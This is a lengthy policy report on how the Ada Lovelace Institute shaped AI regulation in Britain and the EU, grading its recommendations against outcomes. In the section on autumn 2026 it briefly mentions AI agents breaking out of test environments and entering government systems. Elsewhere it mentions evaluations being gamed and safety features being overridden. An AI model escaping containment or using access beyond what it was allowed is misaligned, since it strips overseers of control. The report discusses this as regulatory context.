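# The Ada Lovelace Institute's influence on AI policy in the UK and the EU

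## The institute, its approach and how to judge its influence

The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research institute in London. It studies how data and artificial intelligence affect people and society, and advises governments on how to regulate them. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for social research, set it up in 2018 and named it after the nineteenth-century mathematician. The institute has advised on whether Britain needs an AI regulator, what the EU should require of companies that build large AI models, and when police may scan faces in the street. Some of what governments then did resembles its advice, but this does not prove influence, since governments take advice from many people at once and sometimes arrive at an idea by themselves.

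### Origins, money and people

The Nuffield Foundation committed £5 million over five years to start the institute. As a precedent, it had in mind the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which it founded in 1991 and which did roughly the same work for biology and medicine that the institute would do for data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* names eight founding partners: the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national centre for data science and AI), the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Statistical Society, the bioethics council, the Wellcome Trust, the philanthropic organisation Luminate and the technology industry's trade association, techUK.

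The institute is still legally part of the foundation, which employs its staff, but it has its own board to guard its independence. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements* (2026), the institute spent £2.87 million in 2025, down from £3.23 million in 2024, and had about 26 staff. Income from outside grants fell much more steeply, from £1.86 million to £376,000. Outside money covered half of the institute's spending in 2024 and about a quarter in 2025. Elsewhere the report describes increased spending on the institute and more third-party funding, which the foundation's accounts contradict. The foundation's commitment to the institute runs to 2029.

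The Ada Lovelace Institute's outside money comes from research funders and philanthropies. Its *Our funders* page lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation, and the American MacArthur Foundation's *Nuffield Foundation* grant page records $500,000 for the institute over two years from 2023. No technology company appears among them. The board does include people from industry. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Professor Shannon Vallor appointed to Oversight Board of the Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that a research director at Google DeepMind and the head of responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture joined at the same time as Vallor, a philosopher of technology. Julie Maxton chairs the board. The director is Gaia Marcus, who used to run data strategy at the UK government's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the Centre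 for Science and Policy's *Gaia Marcus*.

Most of the institute's output is research, some of it legal. In March 2022 it published an opinion on the EU's draft AI Act, which it had commissioned from the law professor Lilian Edwards. The opinion is one of many titles listed in the institute's *Input to the Global Digital Compact*, a submission to a UN consultation. The institute also runs national surveys of attitudes to AI with the Alan Turing Institute, and it organises public deliberation. In a citizens' jury, the fullest form of deliberation, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence over several sessions, questions the experts and writes recommendations. Unlike a survey, a jury records what people think after they have learned more about the subject, but its sample is far smaller.

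The institute then takes the findings to decision-makers. According to the Nuffield Foundation's account of 2025, it condensed six years of work and more than 30 reports on AI in public services into two short policy briefings. It also gave evidence on the subject to two House of Commons committees. It helped draft an amendment to a data protection bill then before Parliament, to stop large technology companies from stretching an exemption meant for scientific research.

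### The sociotechnical approach

The Ada Lovelace Institute calls its approach sociotechnical, which means judging a technology by the people, organisations and setting around it as well as its technical properties. The institute adds that the setting affects what a technology does and is also changed by it.

A model that reads chest scans for signs of cancer might, in testing, catch 90% of cancers and raise a false alarm on 10% of healthy patients. If one hospital used it on patients referred with symptoms, one in ten of whom had cancer, it would flag 90 real cancers and 90 healthy people in every 1,000 scans, so half its alarms would be correct. If a second hospital used the same model to screen people without symptoms, one in a hundred of whom had cancer, 1,000 scans would produce 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Only one alarm in twelve would be correct, and after so many false alarms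 a radiologist might well start to dismiss real ones. The first hospital might cut the time its doctors spend on scans the model doesn't flag, so they might catch fewer of the cancers it misses.

People could at least test a single-purpose tool in each place before relying on it there. That is much harder with a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into many products. (Earlier texts often call this a "foundation model".) The model behind a chatbot may also summarise medical notes, write software and sift job applications, and its developer cannot foresee every use. Developers and governments therefore rely on model evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, usually before or apart from its use in a product. An evaluator might ask a model several hundred chemistry questions or have it try to break into a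 practice computer network. The institute considers such tests useful but insufficient by themselves, as UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* summarises.

One weakness of the approach as a guide to policy is that people can accept all of it and still disagree about what the law should be. The UK government reasons that because risk depends on the setting, the regulators who know each setting should handle it, such as the medicines regulator for diagnostic tools and the financial regulator for lending. Others may accept the same premise but conclude that somebody has to oversee the whole system, because general-purpose models cross the boundaries between regulators and some settings have no regulator. The institute leans towards the second view, but it needs arguments beyond the approach itself to support it.

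### What others make of it

Both views came up in the House of Lords on 4 June 2026, in a short debate on whether the UK needs an AI law covering all sectors. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, records two peers citing the institute. Lord Holmes of Richmond, the Conservative who called the debate, spoke of "the great Ada Lovelace Institute" and quoted its judgement that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones cited its polling, which found that 89% of the public want an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers and 48% reject looser rules as a way to keep pace with other countries.

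This shows real respect from two of the peers who follow the subject most closely. Both were already firm advocates of regulation, however, so the debate shows the institute supplying evidence to allies but gives no sign that it changed anyone's mind. Other speakers argued against the kind of regulator the institute favours, without mentioning the institute. Lord Harper wanted existing regulators to apply a common set of principles. Lord Markham thought that no single body could cover health, defence and the media at once. Lord Young of Acton feared that compliance costs would protect large companies from small rivals. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that AI has too many applications for one regime and that most systems should be regulated at the point of use by existing regulators. Lord Holmes asked her what happens where no competent regulator exists. The sociotechnical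 approach leaves this gap open if it is read as a case for regulating sector by sector.

Industry greeted the institute warmly at the start. techUK (2018) welcomed its launch, but as a founding partner it was hardly a detached observer.

Another objection is that the institute uses the word "safety" too broadly, applying it to biased recruitment tools and unreliable medical ones as well as to models that could help somebody build a weapon. Governments have few people able to test advanced AI, and the argument is that everyday harms, which are easier to document, will take up most of their time and leave too little for dangers that could kill very many people. No peer put this to the institute in June, but several expressed the underlying concern. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, who supports a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful models, said that regulation at the point of use misses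 risks that arise when a company develops a model. His example was Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its dangerous capabilities. The Bishop of Hereford called the risks "systemic, and potentially catastrophic", and therefore unsuited to regulation one sector at a time.

The Ada Lovelace Institute keeps its distance from people who fear that AI could end humanity and who see today's harms as minor by comparison. In its strategy, it counts their view among several accounts of AI that will each prove incomplete if taken alone.

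The institute could reply that severe risks have a social side too. Anthropic protected the public from Mythos by giving the model to selected partners first, which limited who could use it without changing its capabilities. The institute could also reply that the two camps often want the same laws. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute asked for a regulator able to compel access to models and set conditions on their release. Someone who fears catastrophe would ask for much the same. The objection therefore loses most of its force on the law, but it keeps some on staff and budgets. Even under a wider definition of safety, a specialist who spends the spring on hospital software is not available to test whether a new model can attack power grids.

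### How to judge influence

Policy advice in Britain can be taken up in documents that carry very different weight. A white paper sets out what the government intends to do but is not binding. A bill is a draft law that any member of either House can introduce, but it has no legal effect until Parliament passes it, and bills without government support rarely pass. A select committee report contains the findings of a cross-party group of MPs or peers who have taken evidence on a subject. The government is expected to respond to the report but can reject its recommendations. A recommendation that appears in a committee's report has therefore gained the support of some parliamentarians, which counts for much less than a minister's support.

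Four grades capture these differences:

- *Taken up*: a government or legislature adopted the substance of the recommendation, in law or in settled policy.
- *Partly taken up*: it adopted a narrower or weaker version.
- *Endorsed in Parliament only*: members or a committee backed the recommendation, and the government did not act on it.
- *Not taken up*: neither happened.

The 2025 data protection amendment is a fair example of the second grade of influence. According to the Nuffield Foundation, it led to a clarification in Parliament of the intended meaning of "scientific research" and a promise of early guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. These results were more concrete than a speech of support but fell short of a new legal definition.

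A grade describes an outcome but does not show who caused it. Five kinds of evidence help with attribution. Matching text is among the best if the wording is unusual. A distinctive definition that moves from a briefing into a statute is unlikely to be a coincidence, while "independent oversight" could have come from anyone. Timing can rule out influence, since advice published after a decision did not cause it, but it is weak evidence of influence otherwise. Acknowledgement by decision-makers counts for more, although a footnote in a consultation paper may mean only that an official needed a reference. Attribution is also weaker when many others asked for the same thing, since one of forty organisations that wanted a measure can claim little more than a share in the pressure. Lastly, staff sometimes move into government and take their ideas with them. Marcus's career went the other way, which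 would help the institute understand officials but is no evidence that they adopted its views.

The Ada Lovelace Institute describes its effects more loosely. Its strategy lists five areas of impact: policy and law; the practice of regulators, public bodies and companies; understanding and awareness of a problem; the attitudes of people in politics and the media; and the capability of groups and institutions to respond. The institute says it contributes alongside others and does not claim to be the sole cause of any change. This is a sensible description for a small organisation, but it is hard to prove wrong, because almost any report raises somebody's awareness of something. The four grades apply mainly to the first area, where there is a text to check, so they will miss effects such as a hospital manager buying a different product after reading a briefing.

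The institute has itself argued for a stricter test in *Measuring Up*, its May 2026 report on whether rules and safeguards for AI work. According to Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, its main complaint is that governments count processes, such as published principles and completed risk assessments, when they should find out whether harm went down. "Good governance cannot simply be assumed from the existence of governance mechanisms," the institute wrote. The same test applies to the institute's own influence. For 2025 the Nuffield Foundation counts 55 mentions in Parliament, four appearances before select committees and 2,012 references in the media, for itself and its three centres together. These figures measure activity, and a mention in Parliament may or may not be followed by a change in the law.

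The COVID-19 pandemic provides a test case, because the institute lists the "adoption and design" of contact tracing among the things it has influenced. In April 2020 it published *Exit through the App Store?*, a rapid evidence review intended, according to the University of Southampton (2020), to inform how the government and the NHS adopted technical solutions. The institute advised against immediately launching a national contact-tracing app because there was too little evidence that one would work. It also wanted an Act of Parliament to limit who could use the data, for what and for how long.

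The government went ahead with a trial on the Isle of Wight in May, using an app that sent records of contacts to a central database. It abandoned that design in June. In September it launched a different app in England and Wales, built on a system from Apple and Google that matched contacts on the phone itself. Under the grading scheme, the advice to wait counts as partly taken up. The call for legislation counts as endorsed in Parliament only, because the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a select committee of both Houses, asked for such a law in May, but ministers declined and never brought one in.

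The timing fits the claim, but the change is hard to attribute to the institute because others were also pressing for it. Well over a hundred British security and privacy researchers had signed a public letter in April warning about a central database, and the committee was pressing ministers as well. Apple's restrictions on Bluetooth also kept the first app from detecting most iPhones reliably, so it would have failed whatever anybody had advised. The Ada Lovelace Institute names no decision that went differently because of its review and quotes no official who credits it. The institute very probably helped to make caution respectable in the spring of 2020, but the problem with iPhones is enough to explain the change of design.

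## UK AI regulation and the powers of the AI Safety Institute

The UK government set out its plan for regulating AI in a white paper in March 2023. Ministers wanted existing regulators, rather than a new one, to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions and obtain redress. A central team in government would watch for risks across the economy and help the regulators coordinate.

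### The 18 recommendations

The Ada Lovelace Institute replied in July 2023 with *Regulating AI in the UK*, which made 18 recommendations grouped under coverage, capability and urgency. The institute asked whether the rules would cover every part of the economy, whether regulators had the money, staff and powers to apply them, and whether the government would act quickly enough on general-purpose models.

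The Ada Lovelace Institute's main complaint about coverage was that some areas where AI affects people had no regulator that could apply the government's AI principles. Nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment, for example, and government departments that use AI to administer benefits or detect tax fraud often have no outside regulator. The institute proposed piloting an AI ombudsman, who would help people with complaints, refer them to the right regulator where there was one, and report problems to the government. Businesses were already getting an advice service on AI rules, and the institute noted that citizens had no equivalent.

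To strengthen regulators' capability, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a legal duty on them to apply the government's AI principles. A duty to "have regard" to the principles would not be enough, since a regulator could meet it by mentioning them in a strategy document, so the institute also wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament. Many regulators could act only when somebody sold or used a product, so they would struggle to reach the company that had built the underlying model, even though that company might be best able to fix a fault.

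| Recommendation of July 2023 | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot an AI ombudsman | No ombudsman; a select committee wants a single body to hear concerns about AI | Endorsed in Parliament only |
| Put a legal duty on regulators to apply the principles | The government kept the principles non-statutory | Endorsed in Parliament only |
| Explore common powers for regulators, including powers over developers before release | The government promised a review of powers in 2024, but no common set followed | Endorsed in Parliament only |
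| Fund regulators on the scale of other safety regimes | £10 million in 2024 and a later fund for AI skills | Partly taken up |
| Rethink the data protection bill's weaker safeguards | The 2025 Act dropped some of the changes but loosened the rules on automated decisions | Partly taken up |
| Make time for a law on general-purpose models | Labour promised a bill but has not introduced one | Endorsed in Parliament only |
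| Make developers of these models report to the government | No general duty; a select committee wants mandatory reporting of incidents | Endorsed in Parliament only |

The legal duty complicates the institute's own account of its influence. In the longer report that accompanied the briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that the government had adopted several of its 2021 recommendations, including statutory rules for regulators to apply and central functions to support them. The government did set up the central team. But in the white paper it only expected to introduce the statutory rules, and put them off until Parliament had time. In its consultation response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government kept the principles non-statutory because this made them easier to adapt. The idea of a legal duty still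 has supporters in Parliament. In June 2026, Lord Holmes asked for a somewhat different set of principles "on a statutory footing", in a debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2026).

Even the central team is weak evidence of the Ada Lovelace Institute's influence, because any scheme that divides oversight of one technology among a dozen or more regulators needs someone to coordinate them. Officials could have reached that conclusion on their own.

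The Ada Lovelace Institute compared funding for AI regulation with funding for the regulation of aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where annual budgets run to tens of millions of pounds or more. The government's £10 million, divided equally among the 14 regulators it asked for AI plans, would have given each about £700,000. The institute had singled out the Equality and Human Rights Commission as needing more. In February 2026 the commission's chair told a parliamentary committee that its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

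The data protection bill lapsed because of the 2024 general election rather than the institute's influence. Labour's replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, left out a plan the institute had opposed, which would have limited most record-keeping and similar duties to high-risk uses of data. The institute lost on automated decisions, however. Previously, an organisation could leave a significant decision about a person entirely to a machine only if the person explicitly consented, a contract required it or a law allowed it. The Act permits such decisions more widely, as long as the organisation tells the person, lets them object and offers a human review. The old limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

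One of the institute's arguments reappears in the government's response. The institute had warned that legal responsibility would fall on whoever used an AI tool last, even if the company that built the model was at fault. The department illustrated this with an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool that another company has built on a foreign model trained on biased data. The accountancy firm then faces the discrimination claim. The resemblance is close, but lawyers had been making the same point about software supply chains for some time, and the department offered only analysis, whereas the institute had asked for a change in the law.

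### Why testing a model is not enough

The government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, around the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. AISI tests the most capable models and studies their risks. Leading developers agreed at the summit to let governments test their models, but no law required them to.

Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) gave three reasons why this arrangement could not show that AI products were safe. The institute had talked to dozens of people who worked on evaluations in companies, universities and charities, and to experts on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals.

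Developers can game the tests by training a model on the questions an evaluator will ask, or by choosing the tests on which it does well. Existing tests also covered some risks much better than others and were particularly poor at detecting harm to minority groups.

AISI may test a different version of a model from the one people use. Small changes to a product can alter the model's behaviour unpredictably and sometimes override its safety features, so AISI might approve of a model and still know little about the chatbot that the company sells a few months later.

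The last reason comes from the sociotechnical approach. A regulator can weigh a cancer drug's benefits against its harms because it knows roughly who will take the drug, at what dose and for what disease, whereas an evaluator testing a general-purpose model doesn't know who will use the products that others build on it, how, or for what purpose.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to work with sectoral regulators on ways of testing products where people use them, perhaps starting with the tools the government was piloting on its own staff. It also called for statutory powers to make companies hand over models, training data and documentation, and to block the release of models or products that looked too unsafe. Press reports at the time suggested that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI access to their latest models before release. When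 AISI had access, it could usually send a model questions but could not inspect its training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this with a medicines regulator that tested drugs to the manufacturer's standards and had no right to refuse them. It estimated that a proper system would cost more than £100 million a year, which a levy on industry might have to cover.

The first two reasons are arguments for better and more frequent tests, and AISI's scientists would probably accept them. The third is harder to reconcile with the request for a power to block models. If testing a model reveals little about the products built on it, a regulator may be wrong to ban the model because of a test. A partial answer is that danger is easier to demonstrate than safety. A model that gives an evaluator a working recipe for a nerve agent is a problem in any product, whereas one that refuses might still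 give bad medical advice. Model evaluations can therefore justify stopping some releases. Pre-market approval like that for medicines would require the developer to show that the product is safe, which the Ada Lovelace Institute itself argues model tests cannot do. Its case is strong for access and a power to stop releases, but weaker for full approval of general-purpose models before anyone knows their uses.

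### From safety to security

AISI's original remit covered some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's concerns. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said that governments needed "technical and sociotechnical expertise" and listed effects on society among the things AISI would evaluate. The word "sociotechnical" suggests the Ada Lovelace Institute's influence but is too common to prove it. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London were already using it in the 1950s, in studies of coal mines.

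In May 2024, five days after the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Safety first?*, the government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on how to protect society from the effects of AI. This came close to what the institute wanted, but a blog post could not have produced a grant programme in five days. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) also talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about what it learns from testing. That falls well short of designing product tests with the regulators of health, finance and employment, so the request for testing in context barely counts as partly taken up.

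In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports plans for a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with the national security agencies. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle, the Ada Lovelace Institute's associate director for law and policy, was disappointed by what looked to him like a pivot away from safety. He later told a parliamentary committee that AISI had dropped bias in algorithms from its stated agenda. A wide definition of safety had been one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's most consistent demands since 2023, but any influence it had over AISI's remit was not enough to prevent these changes.

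The change did little to weaken AISI's standing as a laboratory. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes it as the only well-resourced body of its kind, even though seven other countries had set up their own. AISI still tests leading models before their release, but only with the companies' consent. The EU, by contrast, has legal powers over the providers of such models.

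### The bill that did not come

Labour won the 2024 election with a promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the bill was repeatedly delayed. In August 2025, while a consultation was still expected, the Ada Lovelace Institute published five tests for the bill. According to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025), these included who decides what "safe" means, how the government could know that a system is safe to deploy, and which powers regulators could use to intervene.

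Birtwistle gave evidence that October to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, at the first public session of its inquiry into AI. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), shows policy moving away from the institute's positions. Ministers had told regulators to support economic growth and planned to cut the cost of regulation to business by a quarter. Birtwistle expected the AI bill to be too narrow to address systems already in use, such as ChatGPT.

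There is a respectable case for a narrow bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a comprehensive strategy that combines a first law on the most advanced models, adequate money and powers for sectoral regulators, and a published plan for the remaining gaps. It also warns that governments know much less about these models than the developers do, which makes any rule difficult to enforce. A short bill should also be quicker to agree than one that touches every department. So far, though, the narrower scope has not sped up the process, as the government has still not produced the narrow bill it planned.

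Some would rather wait before regulating AI. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton who testified alongside Birtwistle, passed on a colleague's view that it is sometimes good to be second. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member, asked whether it was better to regulate in uncertainty or risk acting too late. Birtwistle replied that the evidence on current harms was already mature and that only the extreme risks from frontier AI remained poorly understood. He also said that Parliament had options between no rules and a heavy rulebook. It could begin with duties it was certain to need, such as transparency from the largest companies. It could also set up institutions first and let them write detailed standards later, as it had done for self-driving vehicles, or give regulators a reserve power to remove products from the market.

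None of those measures requires predicting what models will do in five years, which answers the case for delay well enough. Birtwistle added that 72% of the public would be more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. That gives politicians a reason to act but doesn't show which law would work.

The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing before the same committee in February 2026. He said that AISI had better access to unreleased models than any comparable body in the world, and that he had seen no reason to change its design (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He thought AI was more like the internet than a medicine, so regulators should mostly check compliance after release. When Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked whether the government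 had completed an analysis of gaps in AI regulation, he said he had not seen a single one. His department looked for gaps harm by harm, and he gave the example of chatbots outside the Online Safety Act, for which ministers were taking new powers.

Narayan also welcomed the shift in international debate from the distant risks discussed at Bletchley, in what he called an "insular, elite conversation", to harms that people experience now. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for almost the same shift in 2023. Unlike the institute, he concluded that specific harms call for specific fixes and that a general AI law is unnecessary.

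The AI Safety Institute (AISI) may well see more unreleased models than anyone else, partly because companies are more willing to give access to scientists who cannot penalise them. But a company can withdraw that access when it is most needed. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes making access a condition of doing business in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. That would probably persuade a large developer with many British customers, but it would do little about a model that anyone can download from abroad.

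### The committees of autumn 2026

The politics of AI regulation changed in the second half of 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and got into government systems. A new prime minister had taken office in July and promoted Narayan to attend Cabinet. Two select committees then called for legislation within ten weeks of each other.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill and a new independent regulator. The report makes 20 recommendations, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee asks for prior approval of high-risk systems, duties on developers as well as users, and stronger rules on automated decisions. It does not accept that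 having a "human in the loop" is enough to make a decision meaningfully human. The regulator would set codes of practice, punish wrongdoing and act as the central point of contact for concerns, which would give the public part of what the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted from an ombudsman.

Much of this resembles the institute's advice, which the committee had heard at its first session. But the committee held nine more sessions, received over 70 written submissions and had a law professor, Karen Yeung, as its special adviser. It argued that developers pass liability to weaker customers, which the government itself had illustrated in 2024. The institute can fairly claim some influence on the result, but probably not much.

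By October, proposals for AI had been attached to a smaller measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services and their suppliers from attack. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee undertook to compare the new protections with evidence on how companies test their models and report incidents. A cyber security law might help to contain a model that attacks computer networks, but it is unlikely to help somebody whom a recruitment tool has wrongly rejected.

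The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The MPs praised AISI but noted that it "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models. Several of the ten gaps they identified closely match the requests in *Safety first?*: no statutory powers of access, no independent check on companies' claims, no required evidence of safety before release and no power to halt deployment. Others, such as protection for whistleblowers and controls on models that a company uses internally, are not among the Ada Lovelace Institute's 18 recommendations. Those fit better with the evidence of the committee's opening witnesses, who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. The request for statutory powers has therefore been endorsed only in Parliament, and was supported there by evidence from other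 people as well as the institute.

The committees and the Ada Lovelace Institute have differed over who should hold the powers. In 2024 the institute wanted AISI and sectoral regulators to be able to block a release. The human rights committee would give enforcement to a new independent body. The business committee wants elected ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, which also answers the institute's question about who defines "safe". Keeping AISI out of enforcement would let its scientists continue working with companies while someone else issued the orders. The institute moved closer to this arrangement in July 2026, when it called for a regulator.

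## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, giving its officials the kind of legal powers over model developers that AISI lacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute had prepared for the negotiations by opening a base in Brussels, which it announced in *Three proposals to strengthen the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### The trouble with "intended purpose"

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 and modelled it on product-safety law. The company supplying an AI system (the "provider") would state the system's intended purpose, which would determine its risk category. The draft banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and listed others as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider would have to manage its risks, document how it worked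 and check that it met the rules. Most other systems would face few duties or none.

This works well enough for software that ranks job applicants. A large language model has no particular purpose, so it would have stayed off the high-risk list even if other companies built recruitment tools on it. The duties would have fallen on those companies instead.

*Expert opinion* (Edwards, 2022), the legal opinion the institute had commissioned, appeared eight months before ChatGPT. It traces one AI system from research to public use. A researcher publishes an algorithm, a start-up uses it to train a model, a cloud company builds the model into its software, and a government department buys the software to deal with the public. The system becomes high-risk only at the last step, when it reaches the organisation least able to examine or change it. The Council, which represents the governments of the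 member states, had suggested putting duties on whoever adapted a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. Edwards welcomed this but objected that the same amendment freed the original supplier, often Google, Microsoft or Amazon, from responsibility.

### The proposals of 2022 and 2023

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* (2022) accompanied the opinion and made 18 recommendations. The institute's priority was people affected by AI systems, such as a student whose grade depends on one. The draft Act recognised only providers and "users", meaning the organisations running a system. The institute wanted the law to recognise "affected persons" too, and to let them complain to a national authority, go to court where relevant, bring collective actions and obtain information.

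It also wanted civil society organisations to help write technical standards, and the Commission to review the standards before anyone used them. The draft left much of the detail to standards bodies in which industry has most of the influence. A company that followed their standards could presume it was obeying the law, so a technical committee might in effect decide how much human oversight a welfare decision needs.

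The institute proposed judging risk by a system's "reasonably foreseeable purpose". Its example was pattern-recognition software that can both tell pastries apart and identify cancerous cells. The provider would have to consider the medical use even if it advertised the software only for pastries. The test is much harder to apply to a language model, because almost any office task is foreseeable. It would make every such model high-risk if applied strictly and would change little if applied loosely. The institute acknowledged that it was still working on amendments for general-purpose AI.

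By the autumn of 2023 ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and the European Parliament had adopted a version of the Act with duties for foundation models. Its members (MEPs) then began final negotiations with the Council and the Commission. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) advised the negotiators on five areas:

- *Central regulation.* An EU AI Office would monitor developments, coordinate cases that crossed borders and inspect companies. It would have a budget comparable to those of aviation or nuclear regulators, partly from a levy on large developers.
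- *Foundation models.* Developers would notify regulators when they began a large training run, pass an independent assessment before release, and release models gradually. They could not escape responsibility with a disclaimer, as the Council's text seemed to allow, and open-source models would get no general exemption.
- *Inspection after release.* Vetted researchers would test models with protection from legal retaliation, and a new Benchmarking Institute would develop ways to measure safety.
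- *Risk categories.* The Commission's high-risk list would stand, without exceptions for providers who judged their own systems harmless.
- *Affected persons.* Organisations would assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. People could complain, go to court and demand explanations, and a standing citizens' panel would advise the AI Office.

Independent assessment was the most demanding of these. The institute argued that companies' self-assessments and audits by firms they hire have proved less reliable than accredited or official audits. It also argued that one good audit would help the thousands of businesses that build on a model. Accredited auditors would have full access to the model and its data, and the developer would have to prove that the model was safe.

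Very few people could have carried out such audits in 2023, and the institute suggested that regulators borrow outside experts at first. The lack of agreed measures was a harder problem, because an auditor cannot certify a model as safe without a standard to test it against. The Benchmarking Institute was meant to supply these measures, but it would probably have needed years to do so.

### What the Act requires

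*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes general-purpose AI as one of the most controversial subjects of the negotiations. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged the European Parliament's approach. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. They chose binding rules over "a mere voluntary commitment" (Fox, 2023, *Base model regulation in the AI Act*).

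The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and more on providers of the most capable ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, all providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

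Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both figures would raise the total to 2.4 × 10^25, which is above it. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated the cost of reaching the threshold at tens of millions of euros.

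Compute is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less compute. The Commission can therefore designate models that fall below the threshold and change the threshold.

The table grades the text of the Act alone. "Endorsed in Parliament only" refers here to the European Parliament's version of 2023.

| Article | What the institute wanted | What the Act provides | Grade |
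|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | "Deployers" in place of "users", and a definition of "affected persons" | Both terms, but a definition only of the first | Partly taken up |
| 3 | Risk judged by reasonably foreseeable purpose | "Intended purpose" stays | Not taken up |
| 6 | No exceptions to the high-risk list | Exceptions for listed systems that their providers judge to pose no significant risk | Not taken up |
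| 27 | Fundamental rights assessment before a high-risk system goes into use | A duty on public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | Partly taken up |
| 40 | Civil society voice in standards | A call for balanced representation, without guaranteed seats | Partly taken up |
| 51 and 55 | Further duties for the most significant models | Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Taken up |
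| 52 | Notice at the start of large training runs, with evaluation results | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold | Partly taken up |
| 53 | Full duties on all model providers, including open-source ones | Mainly documentation, with lighter duties for open-source models unless they pose systemic risk | Partly taken up |
| 55 | Independent assessment before release | Providers evaluate their own models | Not taken up |
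| 64, 68 and 92 | A well-funded AI Office with powers of inspection | An AI Office that can evaluate models, with advice from a scientific panel, but no levy | Partly taken up |
| 85 | An effective right to complain | Anyone may complain, but the authority need not give them a decision | Partly taken up |
| 86 | Explanations of individual decisions | Explanations of significant decisions that rely on most kinds of high-risk system | Taken up |
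| 110 | Collective action | Representative actions on behalf of consumers | Partly taken up |
| None | A right to go to court under the Act | Reliance on existing law | Endorsed in Parliament only |
| None | Staged release and access for vetted researchers | Nothing | Not taken up |

The largest gap is in independent assessment. The wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* requires the provider itself to "perform model evaluation". The AI Office may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so if a company's documents are not enough or a systemic risk needs investigation. However, developers do not have to wait for the results before selling a model.

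Outsiders will also learn little about the models. *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act* counts 31 requirements on developers and classes 87% of them as disclosures, but only one of these is to the public. This weakens the institute's plan for ongoing inspection, which depended on researchers and affected people being able to spot problems.

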